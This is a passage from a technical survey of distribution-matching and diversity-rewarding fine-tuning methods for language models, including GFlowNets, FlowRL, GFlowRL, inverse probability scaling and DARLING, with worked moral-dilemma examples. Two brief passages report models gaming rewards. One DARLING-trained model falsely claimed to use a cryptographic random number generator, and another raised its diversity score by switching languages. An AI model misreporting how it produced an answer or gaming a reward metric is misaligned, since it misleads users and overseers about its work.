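Deviation can be calculated with any distance measure, so a developer could base it on the stories' morals. Suppose a classifier labels each story's moral, and the distance is 0 between stories with the same moral and 1 between stories with opposed morals. If three of four stories approve of Mara's decision and one condemns it, each approving story has an average distance of 1/3 and the condemning story has an average distance of 1. After rescaling, the condemning story gets a weight of 4 and the others get 0. The model would then learn nothing from readers' preference for an approving story, and the minority view would replace the majority view instead of appearing alongside it. Chung and colleagues' minimum weight of 0.1 would reduce this effect, but the condemning story would still count 40 times as much as each approving story.

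## GFlowNet fine-tuning: sampling answers in proportion to reward

Weighting stories by how unusual they are can push a minority view from almost nothing to almost everything, because the objective sets no target for how often each view should appear. Training a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, does set a target. It aims to make the probability of each answer proportional to its reward, so an answer with twice the reward should appear twice as often. Researchers first developed GFlowNets for scientific discovery, where a chemist may want many promising molecules instead of one. For language models, the approach is called distribution matching, because it trains the policy towards a whole target distribution.

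### Flow through a tree of tokens

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, so its possible answers form a tree. The root is the empty answer, each branch adds a token, and each leaf is a finished answer. A GFlowNet assigns a quantity called flow to every point in the tree. The flow into a partial answer equals the total flow out of it, and the flow into a finished answer equals that answer's reward.

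Suppose a model has only three possible answers to the question about the nurse, with invented rewards:

- "Yes, report it" has a reward of 3.
- "Yes, tell someone" has a reward of 3.
- "No, stay silent" has a reward of 2.

The flow at the root is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. This total is the normalising constant Z, and dividing each reward by it gives a probability. Of the 8 units, 6 pass through "Yes" and 2 through "No", so the model should begin with "Yes" 6/8 of the time. After "Yes", the flow splits evenly between "report" and "tell". The three answers then have probabilities of 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%, in proportion to their rewards.

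Nobody can calculate Z this way for a real model. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, there are more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of 200 tokens. The trajectory balance loss gets around this by treating Z as something to learn or estimate during training. For a sampled answer y with reward R(y), the loss is

[ln Z + ln π(y) − ln R(y)]²

It is zero when Z × π(y) = R(y). If that holds for every answer, then π(y) = R(y)/Z, and Z must equal the sum of the rewards because the probabilities add up to one.

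If the model currently gives the three answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time and has the correct Z of 8, the products Z × π(y) are 4, 2.4 and 1.6. The rewards are 3, 3 and 2, so the losses are 0.083, 0.050 and 0.050. Training lowers the probability of the first answer and raises the other two until all three losses reach zero.

Other versions of the loss compare the flow at more points. Detailed balance compares it before and after each token, and subtrajectory balance compares it before and after every stretch of the answer. All versions train the model to sample answers in proportion to reward.

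### Two wordings against one

In the example, 75% of the answers favour reporting and 25% oppose it. The difference in reward explains only part of this gap, because rewards of 3 and 2 would give a 60% to 40% split if each stance had a single wording. The rest comes from the second wording of "yes". In general, a stance's share of the answers is proportional to its number of wordings multiplied by their average reward.

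| Wordings of "yes" (reward 3 each) | Wordings of "no" (reward 2 each) | Share of "yes" | Share of "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 10 | 1 | 94% | 6% |
| 2 | 6 | 33% | 67% |

In the last row, the stance with the lower reward appears twice as often as the other.

GFlowNets can correct for a similar problem in chemistry. A program can assemble the same molecule in many different orders, and without a correction, molecules with more possible orders would appear too often. The general form of trajectory balance therefore includes a second set of probabilities, which describe taking the object apart. Text needs no such term, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each string. The correction also wouldn't help when one stance has several wordings, because it applies only to different routes to the same object, and each wording is a separate object with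 its own reward.

### Random numbers, sentences and reasons

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, used GFlowNet losses to fine-tune language models with up to 6 billion parameters. In their simplest example, they asked GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, for a random whole number between 0 and 100. The model strongly favoured some numbers, and its distribution had a KL divergence of 3.37 from uniform. Training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, made the model give mostly valid numbers, but their distribution was still very uneven. GFlowNet training reduced the divergence to below 0.0001.

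PPO could not make the model produce the numbers equally often because every valid number earned the same reward. Once the model gives only valid numbers, none is better than average, so the average gradient is zero. The GFlowNet's reward was also equal for all valid numbers, but it was trained to sample each number in proportion to its reward. Since the reward did not include the original model's probabilities, the target was to produce every valid number equally often.

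The next task was to continue a text by one sentence. The researchers used GPT-2 XL and set the reward to the original model's probability for the sentence, raised to the power 1/T. Soft Preference Learning uses the same whole-answer temperature, T, to flatten a distribution, but here T was below 1, which sharpens the distribution towards likely sentences. For each prompt, they drew eight sentences, recorded the likelihood of the most likely one, and measured variety by the average distance between the sentences' embeddings. The GFlowNet found likelier sentences than diverse beam search, which looks for several likely but different continuations. With five times as much computation, the beam search found sentences about as likely as the GFlowNet's, but less varied.

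The researchers also had a model fill in the missing fourth sentence of five-sentence stories. GPT-4 rated the coherence of the completed stories from 1 to 5. The GFlowNet averaged 3.4, compared with 2.7 for supervised training on the same 900 examples and 4.3 for the human sentences. The scores for this task measured coherence and similarity to the human sentence, so they are little evidence of how varied the model's sentences were.

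Another experiment comes closer to testing variety of reasoning. The model classified sentences from film reviews as objective or subjective, and wrote a reason before each label, such as "This review expresses personal feelings." The reward for a reason was the probability that the original model gave to the reason and the correct label together. To classify a new sentence, the model sampled ten reasons and took a majority vote of the resulting labels. With ten labelled examples, GFlowNet fine-tuning reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 64.3% for supervised training. With 50 examples, supervised training was slightly more accurate, at 89.7% compared with 87.7%.

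The same design could sample different reasons for one moral verdict. It would favour reasons to which the original model already gives high probability, so a rare principle would stay rare unless the developer changed the reward. Hu and colleagues measured the accuracy of the labels but did not measure how much the reasons differed.

### GDPO: flow on preference pairs

*GDPO* (Kwon, Matsunaga and Kim, 2024) adapts the approach to a fixed set of human preferences, so training needs neither a reward model nor new answers. The reward combines the reference model's probability for each token with a signal at the end of the answer that marks it as chosen or rejected. Training uses the detailed balance loss.

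They trained OPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, the chat preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues also used. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with reference answers from the dataset. They based the diversity score on the distance between sentence embeddings.

| Method | Sampling temperature | Diversity | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.0 | 35.3 | 51.8% ± 1.9 |
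| DPO | 1.2 | 42.8 | 46.7% ± 1.8 |
| DPO | 1.5 | 50.8 | 20.6% ± 13.2 |
| GDPO | 1.0 | 69.0 | 43.7% ± 9.0 |

GDPO's answers were almost twice as diverse as DPO's, and DPO's were still less diverse when its temperature was raised. GDPO's average win rate was lower, but the standard error was nine points, so the size of the difference is unclear. On a second task, summarising forum posts, GDPO did worse, probably because good summaries of the same post should be similar.

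Supervised training on the chosen answers, without any preference loss, gave a diversity of 54.6, so GDPO beat DPO partly because DPO had reduced variety. The rest of the advantage, GDPO's lead over supervised training, fell from 14 points at temperature 1.0 to 3 points at 0.8, where the model picks unlikely tokens less often.

Kwon and colleagues worry that narrow answers may under-represent some demographic groups, but their diversity score is a poor measure of differences in viewpoint. In one published example, a user says that heavy drinking makes them feel better. GDPO's three answers decline to give medical advice, ask for more details, and offer information about long-term consequences, which are compatible ways of being cautious. They scored 69.3 for diversity. PPO's three answers scored lower, at 63.4, even though they included both approval ("That's great to hear!") and a warning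 that alcohol damages health.

### FlowRL: long solutions to mathematics problems

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, applied trajectory balance to reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. They begin with a target proportional to exp(β_F r), where r is the reward and β_F controls how strongly the target favours high rewards. They write this setting as β, but it multiplies the reward, whereas the β of the KL penalty divides it. They then multiply the target by the reference model's probability, which gives

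π*(y) = (1/Z) π_ref(y) exp(β_F r(y))

The full FlowRL loss for one answer is

w × [ln Z + (1/|y|) ln π(y) − β_F r̂(y) − (1/|y|) ln π_ref(y)]²

Four parts of this formula need explaining:

- **The normaliser.** A small neural network with three layers reads the main model's internal representation of the prompt and predicts ln Z. It starts from random values and learns alongside the policy.
- **The rescaled reward r̂.** For each prompt, the policy writes eight answers. FlowRL subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does.
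- **Length normalisation.** The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, and solutions can run to about 8,000 tokens. Such large sums made the gradients explode, so FlowRL divides them by the number of tokens |y|.
- **The importance weight w.** To save computation, training reuses answers written by a slightly older version of the policy. The weight is the answer's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one, kept within a narrow range around 1.

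The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 and measured accuracy on six sets of competition and other advanced problems, using 16 answers per problem.

| Method | Average accuracy, 7B model | Average accuracy, 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.0% | 22.7% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 38.3% |
| PPO | 32.0% | 43.3% |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 48.4% |

The abstract reports gains of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO, which are percentage-point differences for the 32B model. On the 7B model, the gains were between three and four points. FlowRL did not score highest on every test. For instance, the 7B model solved 54.5% of problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions after FlowRL and 64.5% after GRPO. On code, FlowRL did best on all three benchmarks.

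Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the diversity of 16 attempted solutions to a problem from AIME, a difficult American math competition, on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant that at least 14 attempts took essentially the same approach, and a score of 5 meant that no approach accounted for more than three. FlowRL's average score was nearly twice that of PPO, the highest-scoring of the other methods.

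This score measures differences in method, which is closer to variety of reasoning than a count of words is. But GPT-4o-mini was not instructed to ignore wrong solutions, and FlowRL's accuracy on AIME was below 25% for both model sizes. Most of the rated solutions were therefore wrong, and 16 different mistakes could score 5. A later experiment used FlowRL on moral dilemmas, but these ratings cover only mathematics.

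### The same target as ordinary training

Because FlowRL's target includes the reference model, it is, before length normalisation, the same as the target of ordinary training with a KL penalty. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless present FlowRL as a shift from maximising reward to matching a distribution. The best policy under the KL-penalised objective is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), which matches FlowRL's unnormalised-length target when β = 1/β_F. FlowRL's β_F of 15 corresponds to β = 0.067, a weaker penalty than the β = 0.1 of the earlier examples. The argument by GX-Chen and colleagues that such objectives lead to collapse therefore also applies to FlowRL's target.

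In their appendix, Zhu and colleagues describe FlowRL as maximising reward and entropy together while staying close to the reference model. It differs mainly from training that has no KL penalty or a very weak one.

The target is also far from proportional to the reward. FlowRL measures rewards in standard deviations, and each one multiplies the odds by e¹⁵, about 3.3 million. This rescaling can make tiny differences decisive. Suppose a reward model gives four answers supporting assisted dying a score of 0.71 and four opposing it a score of 0.70. The standard deviation of the eight scores is 0.005, so the two sides are two standard deviations apart. If the reference model is equally likely to produce either side, the target odds are e³⁰ to 1 for the supporting answers, about ten trillion to 1. With the same raw scores and an ordinary KL penalty at β = 0.067, the odds would be 1.16 to 1.

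Including the reference model also changes the role of wording. The share of a stance in the target becomes proportional to

(the stance's share in the reference model) × (the average of exp(β_F r̂) over the reference model's answers with that stance)

Having more possible wordings no longer gives a stance a larger share of the answers if those wordings only split the same total probability in the reference model. If all rewards are equal, a stance that makes up 1% of the reference model's answers stays at 1%.

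When rewards differ, the few highest-scoring answers largely determine the average. Suppose that one in a thousand of the minority's answers scores one standard deviation above every other answer on either side. The minority's average rises to about 3,270, which raises its share from 1% to 97%. Nearly all of its answers would then be of that high-scoring kind. A stance could therefore become dominant because the reward model happens to give one phrasing of it a high score.

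### What changes in practice

Even with the same target, FlowRL can train differently from ordinary training with a KL penalty. The most visible difference is its squared loss, but this has less effect than it seems to. Zhu and colleagues prove that, on answers freshly sampled from the policy, the average gradient of the trajectory balance loss points in the same direction as the gradient of KL(π ‖ π*). Ordinary training with a KL penalty also reduces this divergence, so ideal versions of the two methods would take the same path on average.

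Stored answers make more difference. The trajectory balance loss can reach zero on every answer at once, so its optimum does not depend on where the training answers come from, provided they cover all possible answers. Hu and colleagues trained on a mixture of answers sampled from the current policy, answers sampled from it at other temperatures, and answers saved from earlier in training. For an arithmetic task, they also added 50 worked solutions to the store at the start.

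This could avoid a limit of MARA, DivPO and *DIVE*, which cannot select a view that the model never expresses. A developer could add human-written arguments against assisted dying to the store, and the loss would move the probability of each one towards its target. But when the target includes the reference model, an argument to which that model assigns an extremely low probability would remain rare unless its reward was high enough to compensate.

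In practice, the choice of training answers affects the result. Removing the importance weights lowered the 7B model's average math accuracy from 35.6% to 26.7%, although the weights should not matter at an ideal optimum.

Length normalisation changes the target itself. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, work out its effect. When the loss is zero for every answer, the policy satisfies

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(|y| × [β_F r(y) − c])

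where c is the value that takes the place of ln Z for that prompt. If all answers have the same length L, this is the earlier target with β_F multiplied by L. For answers of 1,000 tokens, FlowRL's effective setting is 15,000 instead of 15. Fully optimised training would then leave no visible trace of any answer with a slightly lower reward.

If two answers with equal rewards differ in length, they no longer keep their relative odds from the reference model. Suppose β_F r exceeds c by 0.05 for both answers, and one is 100 tokens longer. The longer answer's odds relative to the shorter one increase by a factor of e⁵, or about 150. Liu and colleagues consider this distortion mild because solutions to the same mathematics problem usually have similar lengths, but answers to the same moral question may not. If a model states the majority view in long, balanced essays and a minority view in two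 blunt sentences, length alone could change how often each appears.

This target is extremely narrow, so reaching it can't explain the variety measured in FlowRL's solutions. That variety more likely depends on how training approaches the target and when it stops. The strength of the pull towards the reference model may also matter. Zhu and colleagues ran GRPO and PPO with standard settings, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of the new loss. A fairer test would give GRPO a KL penalty that matches FlowRL's target and compare the variety of the two methods' solutions.

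### GFlowRL: estimating the normaliser from the group

Liu and colleagues found that FlowRL's learned normaliser contributes almost nothing. When they replaced its output with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, average accuracy on the six mathematics tests was 36.2%, slightly above the original's 35.6%. They attribute this to the short training time, because the policy starts as a capable model and needs only small changes, while the normaliser starts untrained and has a few hundred steps to learn a complicated quantity. In FlowRL's published training log, the gradient exploded in 55 of 421 steps.

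There is also a mathematical reason why noise could do so little harm. On fresh answers of equal length, adding the same number to the bracket for every answer leaves the average gradient unchanged, because a policy's probabilities add up to one. The normaliser then affects only how much individual updates vary around that average.

GFlowRL replaces the network with an estimate from the answers that the policy has already written for the prompt. At the target, every answer satisfies

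ln Z = β_F r(y) + ln π_ref(y) − ln π(y)

so GFlowRL averages the right-hand side over the group, using the probabilities of the policy that wrote the answers. Before training reaches the target, this average falls short of the true ln Z by KL(π ‖ π*), the policy's remaining distance from the target. The estimate becomes accurate only as the policy does, but it costs nothing extra and keeps the errors centred around zero. GFlowRL also limits the influence of answers with unusually large errors.

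These changes raised the 7B model's average accuracy to 40.9%. Removing the limit on large errors reduced it to 37.0%. On Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model on which FlowRL failed to converge, GFlowRL reached 83.4% after 30 training steps, compared with 82.4% for GRPO after 100 steps and 81.3% before training.

Liu and colleagues repeated the diversity test on mathematics solutions, averaging five runs of the judge.

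| Method | Diversity, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| PPO | 1.15 |
| GRPO | 1.21 |
| FlowRL | 2.64 |
| GFlowRL | 3.93 |

The scores had a variance of about 0.53, or a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The gap between GFlowRL and GRPO is almost four times as large, so noise in the judge's ratings is unlikely to explain it.

It is less clear that matching the reward distribution causes the gap. Liu and colleagues compare their estimate to the group average that GRPO subtracts from its rewards, which makes the two algorithms look more alike than their names suggest. They also varied β_F from 1 to 15, which should change the target enormously, but average accuracy stayed between 36.4% and 38.2%. Such a narrow range would be surprising if the policies came close to their targets, and is consistent with training stopping long before then. The paper gives a diversity score for only one version of GFlowRL,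 so it is unclear whether a smaller β_F produces more varied solutions, as the theory predicts.

### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues attribute collapse to maximizing average reward itself. They propose inverse probability scaling, a more direct way to make frequency proportional to reward, which divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. If one outcome is ten times as common as another with the same reward, it gets ten times as many updates, each a tenth as large.

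For a model that chooses directly among outcomes, let zᵢ be the score from which the model calculates the probability pᵢ of outcome i. With inverse probability scaling, zᵢ changes at the rate

rᵢ − pᵢ × (sum of all rewards)

The probabilities stop changing when each pᵢ equals rᵢ divided by the sum of all rewards. This is the GFlowNet's original target, with no exponential and no reference model. If two outcomes have equal rewards, the more common one becomes less likely until both are equally likely. Sinha and colleagues prove that this process converges for non-negative rewards. Adding a KL penalty moves the result partway back towards the reference model.

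The algorithm estimates probabilities from the group of answers that GRPO samples. Suppose six of eight answers say that the nurse should report the error, one says that she should not, and one is gibberish. The first seven have a reward of 1 and the gibberish has a reward of 0. Each "yes" gets a scaled reward of 1/0.75, or 1.33, and the "no" gets 1/0.125, or 8. GRPO then compares each answer with the group average of 2, so this update makes "no" more likely and "yes" less likely.

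The developer has to decide what counts as an outcome. If the outcomes are stances, rewards of 3 and 2 produce a 60/40 split, however many wordings each stance has. If the outcomes are exact texts, the method has no effect on long answers. Eight sampled essays are almost always eight different texts, so each has an estimated probability of 1/8. Dividing by that probability multiplies every reward by 8, which leaves their relative sizes unchanged.

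One of the paper's experiments resembles the problem that a single stance can be worded in many ways. In a grid, a policy could reach outcome A by 35 paths and outcome B by 7, with the same reward for both. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both early in training but ended up choosing A almost every time. A target that treated each path as a separate answer would have given A a probability of 35/42, or 83%. With inverse probability scaling and the same entropy bonus, A and B stayed about equally common, though the policy still settled on a few paths to each. For moral questions, this would mean a balance of stances with little variety of wording, whereas a model can satisfy an entropy bonus alone by rewording a single stance.

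The researchers also trained Gemma-3 4B, a small language model, on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which several hypotheses fit the same evidence. The model must propose causal diagrams, arrangements of blocks that match a view from above, or logical formulas. Every valid hypothesis earns a reward of 1. The table shows the percentage of valid hypotheses that each trained model found.

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
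|---|---|---|---|
| Causal diagrams | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| Block arrangements | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Logical formulas | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

FlowRL did no better than GRPO overall, although it is designed to cover many good answers. This is probably because, when all valid answers earn the same reward, FlowRL's target keeps the reference model's imbalance among them, while inverse probability scaling pushes them towards equal frequency. The result suggests that a GFlowNet loss is not enough by itself to preserve variety.

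HypoSpace suits the method because a program can tell whether two answers propose the same hypothesis. For moral questions, a classifier would have to identify each answer's stance, and its mistakes would affect the rewards. The method would also need to keep poorly argued rare answers from outscoring well-argued common ones. In the group of eight, a poorly argued "no" with a reward of 0.2 would get a scaled reward of 0.2/0.125, or 1.6, while a well-argued "yes" would get 1.33.

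The group must also contain the rare stance for scaling to help it. On the causal diagrams, the model found 17.6% of valid hypotheses with groups of 4, compared with 43.9% in the best run with groups of 16. That run treated every probability below 20% as 20%, which capped the reward multiplier at five. Groups larger than 16 did not reliably help. With the same cap, groups of 32 found 25.6% and groups of 64 found 42.2%.

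### Scores and shares of people

Sampling in proportion to reward differs from proportional representation because the reward is a score for an answer, not a count of the people who agree with it. In the three-answer example, the rewards of 3, 3 and 2 would give the view that the nurse should stay silent 25% of the answers, whether 5% or 60% of people held it.

The scores of an ordinary reward model have no natural zero. In the Bradley-Terry model, only gaps between scores affect the predicted choices, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. But it does change a distribution proportional to the scores. Adding 10 to rewards of 3, 3 and 2 would raise the share of "no" from 25% to 32%, while subtracting 1.9 would lower it to 4%. A developer who used such scores directly, whether in a GFlowNet or with inverse probability scaling, would make the share of each stance depend on an arbitrary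 zero point.

Exponentiating the score removes this problem, because the added constant cancels. With two answers, a neutral reference model and β_F = 1, the target matches the raters' split, as Soft Preference Learning does at α = 1. At β_F = 15, even without FlowRL's rescaling, an 80/20 split among raters would become odds of 4¹⁵ to 1, or about a billion to 1.

Even a model that matches raters' preferences may not match the views people hold, because raters judge an answer's style, accuracy and helpfulness as well as its position. Someone who opposes assisted dying, for example, may prefer a clear argument for it to a confused argument against it.

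A developer who wanted answers to follow public opinion could use survey results as rewards. If 70% of people supported a policy and 30% opposed it, every supporting answer could earn 0.7 and every opposing answer 0.3. A plain GFlowNet would still give each stance a total probability proportional to its reward times the number of ways to word it. Inverse probability scaling over stances would produce 70% supporting and 30% opposing answers if the classifier was accurate and both stances appeared in the samples. The developer would also need to check quality, because good and bad arguments for the same stance would earn the same reward. The experiments with GDPO, FlowRL, GFlowRL and inverse probability scaling all used other rewards, based on preferences between answers, correct solutions or the properties of molecules.

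## DARLING: multiplying quality by difference in meaning

Applying inverse probability scaling to answers in ordinary language would require a way to judge which answers mean the same thing. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on human labels to make that judgement. Their method, Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning (DARLING), multiplies an answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning.

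### The reward

For each prompt, the model writes n answers, and the classifier sorts them into clusters with the same meaning. The reward for answer i is

rᵢ × Dᵢ, where Dᵢ = (number of answers in other clusters) / (n − 1)

and rᵢ is the score from a reward model. The paper illustrates this with four jokes about programming. Two of them play on the double meaning of "bug", so each differs from two of the other three answers and has a D of 2/3. The remaining two jokes differ from everything else and have a D of 1.

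GRPO then compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Li and colleagues leave out GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation.

To see how this could affect a moral stance, suppose seven of eight answers say the nurse should report her colleague's error, and each gets a reward of 0.9. The eighth says she should not and gets 0.6. The classifier puts the seven in one cluster and the eighth in another.

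| | Each "yes" | The "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Quality reward | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Compared with the average, quality alone | +0.04 | −0.26 |
| Share of other answers that differ | 1/7 | 1 |
| Quality × difference | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Compared with the average, DARLING | −0.06 | +0.41 |

DARLING makes "no" more common, whereas training on quality alone would make it even rarer. "No" gains in this group as long as its reward is above 0.9/7, or about 0.13, so a poorly argued "no" with a reward of 0.2 would gain too. DARLING has no quality threshold like the one DivPO sets for its preferred answers. If all eight answers had fallen into one cluster, every product would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from the prompt, not even which answer was best.

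### NoveltyBench and its labels

The human labels come from Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, a benchmark that samples ten answers to each of 1,100 prompts and counts how many are distinct. The researchers wrote 100 of the prompts themselves, in four categories:

- **Randomness**, such as rolling an imaginary 20-sided die.
- **Factual questions with many right answers**, such as naming a capital city in Africa.
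- **Creative writing**, such as telling a riddle.
- **Subjective questions**, such as the best car to buy in 2023.

GPT-4o selected the other 1,000 prompts from WildChat to find requests that allow varied answers. WildChat also supplied training prompts for DivPO. A few of the selected prompts touch on public controversies, but one of these asks only for an example of how climate change could be considered natural, which is one side of the argument.

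Two answers count as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same. According to the paper, one of its authors labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule. The researchers used 1,000 pairs to train a classifier and 100 to test it. The main text reports 79% accuracy, but an appendix reports 71%.

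The original classifier could process only 512 tokens, so Li and colleagues used the same labels to train one that could process 8,192. The new classifier was right on 78% of the test pairs, with a standard error of about four percentage points because there were so few pairs. It receives the two answers without the question, so it cannot directly detect whether they differ on the point the user asked about. Neither paper reports accuracy separately for moral questions or for answers that take opposite positions.

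### Results for chat and creative writing

Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with eight answers per prompt. Besides NoveltyBench, they used three tests of quality. On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, GPT-4o compared each model's answers with a baseline's. On EQ-Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared responses to 32 creative writing prompts, and these comparisons gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess. GRPO-Unlikeliness, in the table, is another method that rewards rare answers.

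| Model | Distinct answers in ten | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard, creative writing | EQ-Bench rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 5.28 | 31.9% | 7.1% | 636 |
| 8B, GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% | 61.1% | 659 |
| 8B, DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% | 54.4% | 639 |
| 8B, GRPO-Unlikeliness | 3.53 | 45.6% | 59.5% | 724 |
| 8B, DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 68.8% | 905 |
| 70B, before training | 2.95 | 44.6% | 17.7% | 737 |
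| 70B, GRPO | 2.31 | 73.3% | 89.7% | 1261 |
| 70B, GRPO-Unlikeliness | 3.15 | 69.5% | 84.2% | 1346 |
| 70B, DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% | 91.2% | 1531 |

For the 8B model, DARLING mainly prevented a loss of variety, since 5.49 is only 4% above the starting level. The 70B model started with less variety and gained 44%. GRPO made the 70B model's wording more varied but reduced the number of distinct answers. The share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 91.7% to 94.6%.

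Part of DARLING's improvement over GRPO came from leaving out the division by the standard deviation, which the GRPO baseline kept. Without that division, GRPO's AlpacaEval win rate rose to 52.6% and its Arena-Hard creative writing score to 68.1%, almost the same as DARLING's. The paper claims that rewarding diversity also improves quality, but these two tests support that claim less than the table suggests. The evidence for the gain in distinct answers is stronger, because GRPO gave only 2.28 without the division, while DARLING gave 3.35 even with it.

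The measure of variety was not fully independent of training. The classifier that set DARLING's rewards and the one that counted distinct answers learned from the same labels, so they may share errors that the model could exploit. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which proposes a competing method, provides a partial check. It trained Qwen3-8B with DARLING's recipe and measured variety in other ways. On NoveltyBench prompts, the average distance between embeddings rose from 0.224 to 0.335, compared with 0.380 for DivPO. A score based on whether one answer logically implies another fell slightly, from 0.493 to 0.480. The comparison may have disadvantaged DARLING, because every model received a system prompt assigning it a numbered role, and only the paper's own method had trained with such prompts.

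Before training, the 70B model recommended Amazon in all four published samples to someone shopping for a leather wallet. After DARLING, it recommended Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice. Li and colleagues consider the two Bellroy answers meaningfully distinct because they give different reasons.

Some of the new explanations were false. Asked to pick a number from 1 to 100, the untrained model chose 53 all four times, while the DARLING model chose 53, 73, 67 and 53. In three of its four answers, the DARLING model said the number came from a cryptographically strong random number generator, which it almost certainly did not have. Explanations can earn a reward for being different without being true, and a model might likewise add moral reasons that play no part in how it reaches its verdicts.

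### Multiplying instead of adding

A developer could instead add the quality and difference scores. Li and colleagues warn that the two are on different scales, so the larger could dominate the sum. Suppose gibberish with a quality reward of 0 replaced the "no" in the group of eight. Multiplying would give the gibberish 0 and each "yes" 0.13, while adding would give them 1.0 and 1.04. If difference counted double in the sum, the gibberish would score higher than each "yes", 2.0 to 1.19.

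For the experiment, the researchers put both scores on the same scale before adding them.

| Reward, 8B model | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7% | 61.1% | 33.9% | 2.08 |
| Quality + difference | 53.2% | 69.2% | 32.7% | 5.23 |
| Quality × difference | 55.2% | 68.8% | 31.1% | 5.49 |

Multiplying did better than adding on AlpacaEval and about as well elsewhere, so the researchers chose it mostly for simplicity, since it needs no rescaling or choice of weights. *Forty Shades of Blue* found that when quality and diversity were added, a small weight on diversity produced little extra variety, while weights of 10 and 100 produced much more but reduced accuracy when the model used its numbered roles. It compared the sum with a reward that counts difference only for answers above a quality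 threshold, but did not test multiplication in the same experiment.

Multiplication has its own weakness, because its effect depends on where the reward scale has its zero. If every reward in the example were lower by 1, the "yes" answers would score −0.1 and the "no" −0.4. Multiplying by difference would give −0.014 and −0.4, which would penalise the rare answer for being different. A developer must therefore keep quality scores positive, and even then the choice of zero affects how strongly difference counts.

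Another ablation replaced the classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer. Quality on the chat tests was similar, but the number of distinct answers fell from 5.49 to 3.59. In mathematics, the model increased its diversity score by switching languages or adding remarks after the solution about how hard the problem was.

### Rewarding answers the model finds unlikely

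GRPO-Unlikeliness, the method of He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, doesn't compare meanings. It ranks the G answers in a group by how probable the model finds them, with rank 0 for the most probable, and changes the reward to

r × [1 − 0.25 × (G − rank)/G]

The most probable answer loses 25% of its reward and the least probable loses almost nothing. An answer with a reward of zero stays at zero.

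He and colleagues developed this reward for formal proofs, which a computer can check. They found that GRPO almost never raised the probability of the rarest correct proofs. The GRPO-trained model did better than the original with a few attempts per theorem, but worse with hundreds. In one pass through 9,600 training theorems, with 32 attempts at each, the original model solved 7,707, ordinary GRPO solved 7,860, and GRPO with the new reward and a stronger KL penalty solved 8,023.

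In the nurse example, the reweighting would be too weak to help the minority stance. Even if "no" were the least probable of the eight answers, it would score 0.58, while the most heavily penalised "yes" would score 0.68. The ranking also has the same weakness as DivPO's model-probability criterion, because odd wording can affect an answer's rank more than a rare stance does.

### Different strategies for mathematics

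For mathematics, Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier to recognise whether two solutions use different strategies. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct supplied the labels, and the classifier matched them on 89% of 200 test pairs. Correct solutions received a quality reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0, so an incorrect solution received no overall reward even if its strategy was unusual.

The researchers trained two Qwen3 base models on 10,000 problems and tested them on four sets of competition problems. The table shows the average results across the four sets.

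| Model and method | Right in 1 attempt | Right in any of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, GRPO | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| 4B, DARLING | 26.9% | 61.0% |
| 14B, GRPO | 32.2% | 60.0% |
| 14B, DARLING | 36.1% | 70.2% |

The paper's text gives the 14B model's gain on single attempts as 1.9 percentage points, but the gains in its detailed results average 3.9. Three of the four problem sets have only 30 problems, so a single problem can noticeably change the averages. But DARLING improved both measures for both models, whereas *DIVE* increased the variety of solutions without solving more problems. Like *DIVE*'s reward, DARLING's could favour different reasons for the same moral verdict, but not opposing verdicts.

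### Where two stances would settle

As "no" becomes more common in the nurse example, it differs from fewer of the other answers and its advantage shrinks. Let p be the share of "yes" answers in a very large group. A "yes" then differs from a share 1 − p of the answers and a "no" from a share p. Ignoring the KL penalty and GRPO's normalisation, the shares stop changing when

0.9 × (1 − p) = 0.6 × p

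which gives p = 0.6. The model would settle at 60% "yes" and 40% "no", in proportion to the rewards of 0.9 and 0.6. A plain GFlowNet would reach the same split only if both stances had equally many wordings. DARLING avoids that condition if its classifier puts every wording of a stance in the same cluster. As with a GFlowNet, the result depends on the zero of the reward scale. Adding 1 to both rewards would change the split to 54/46.

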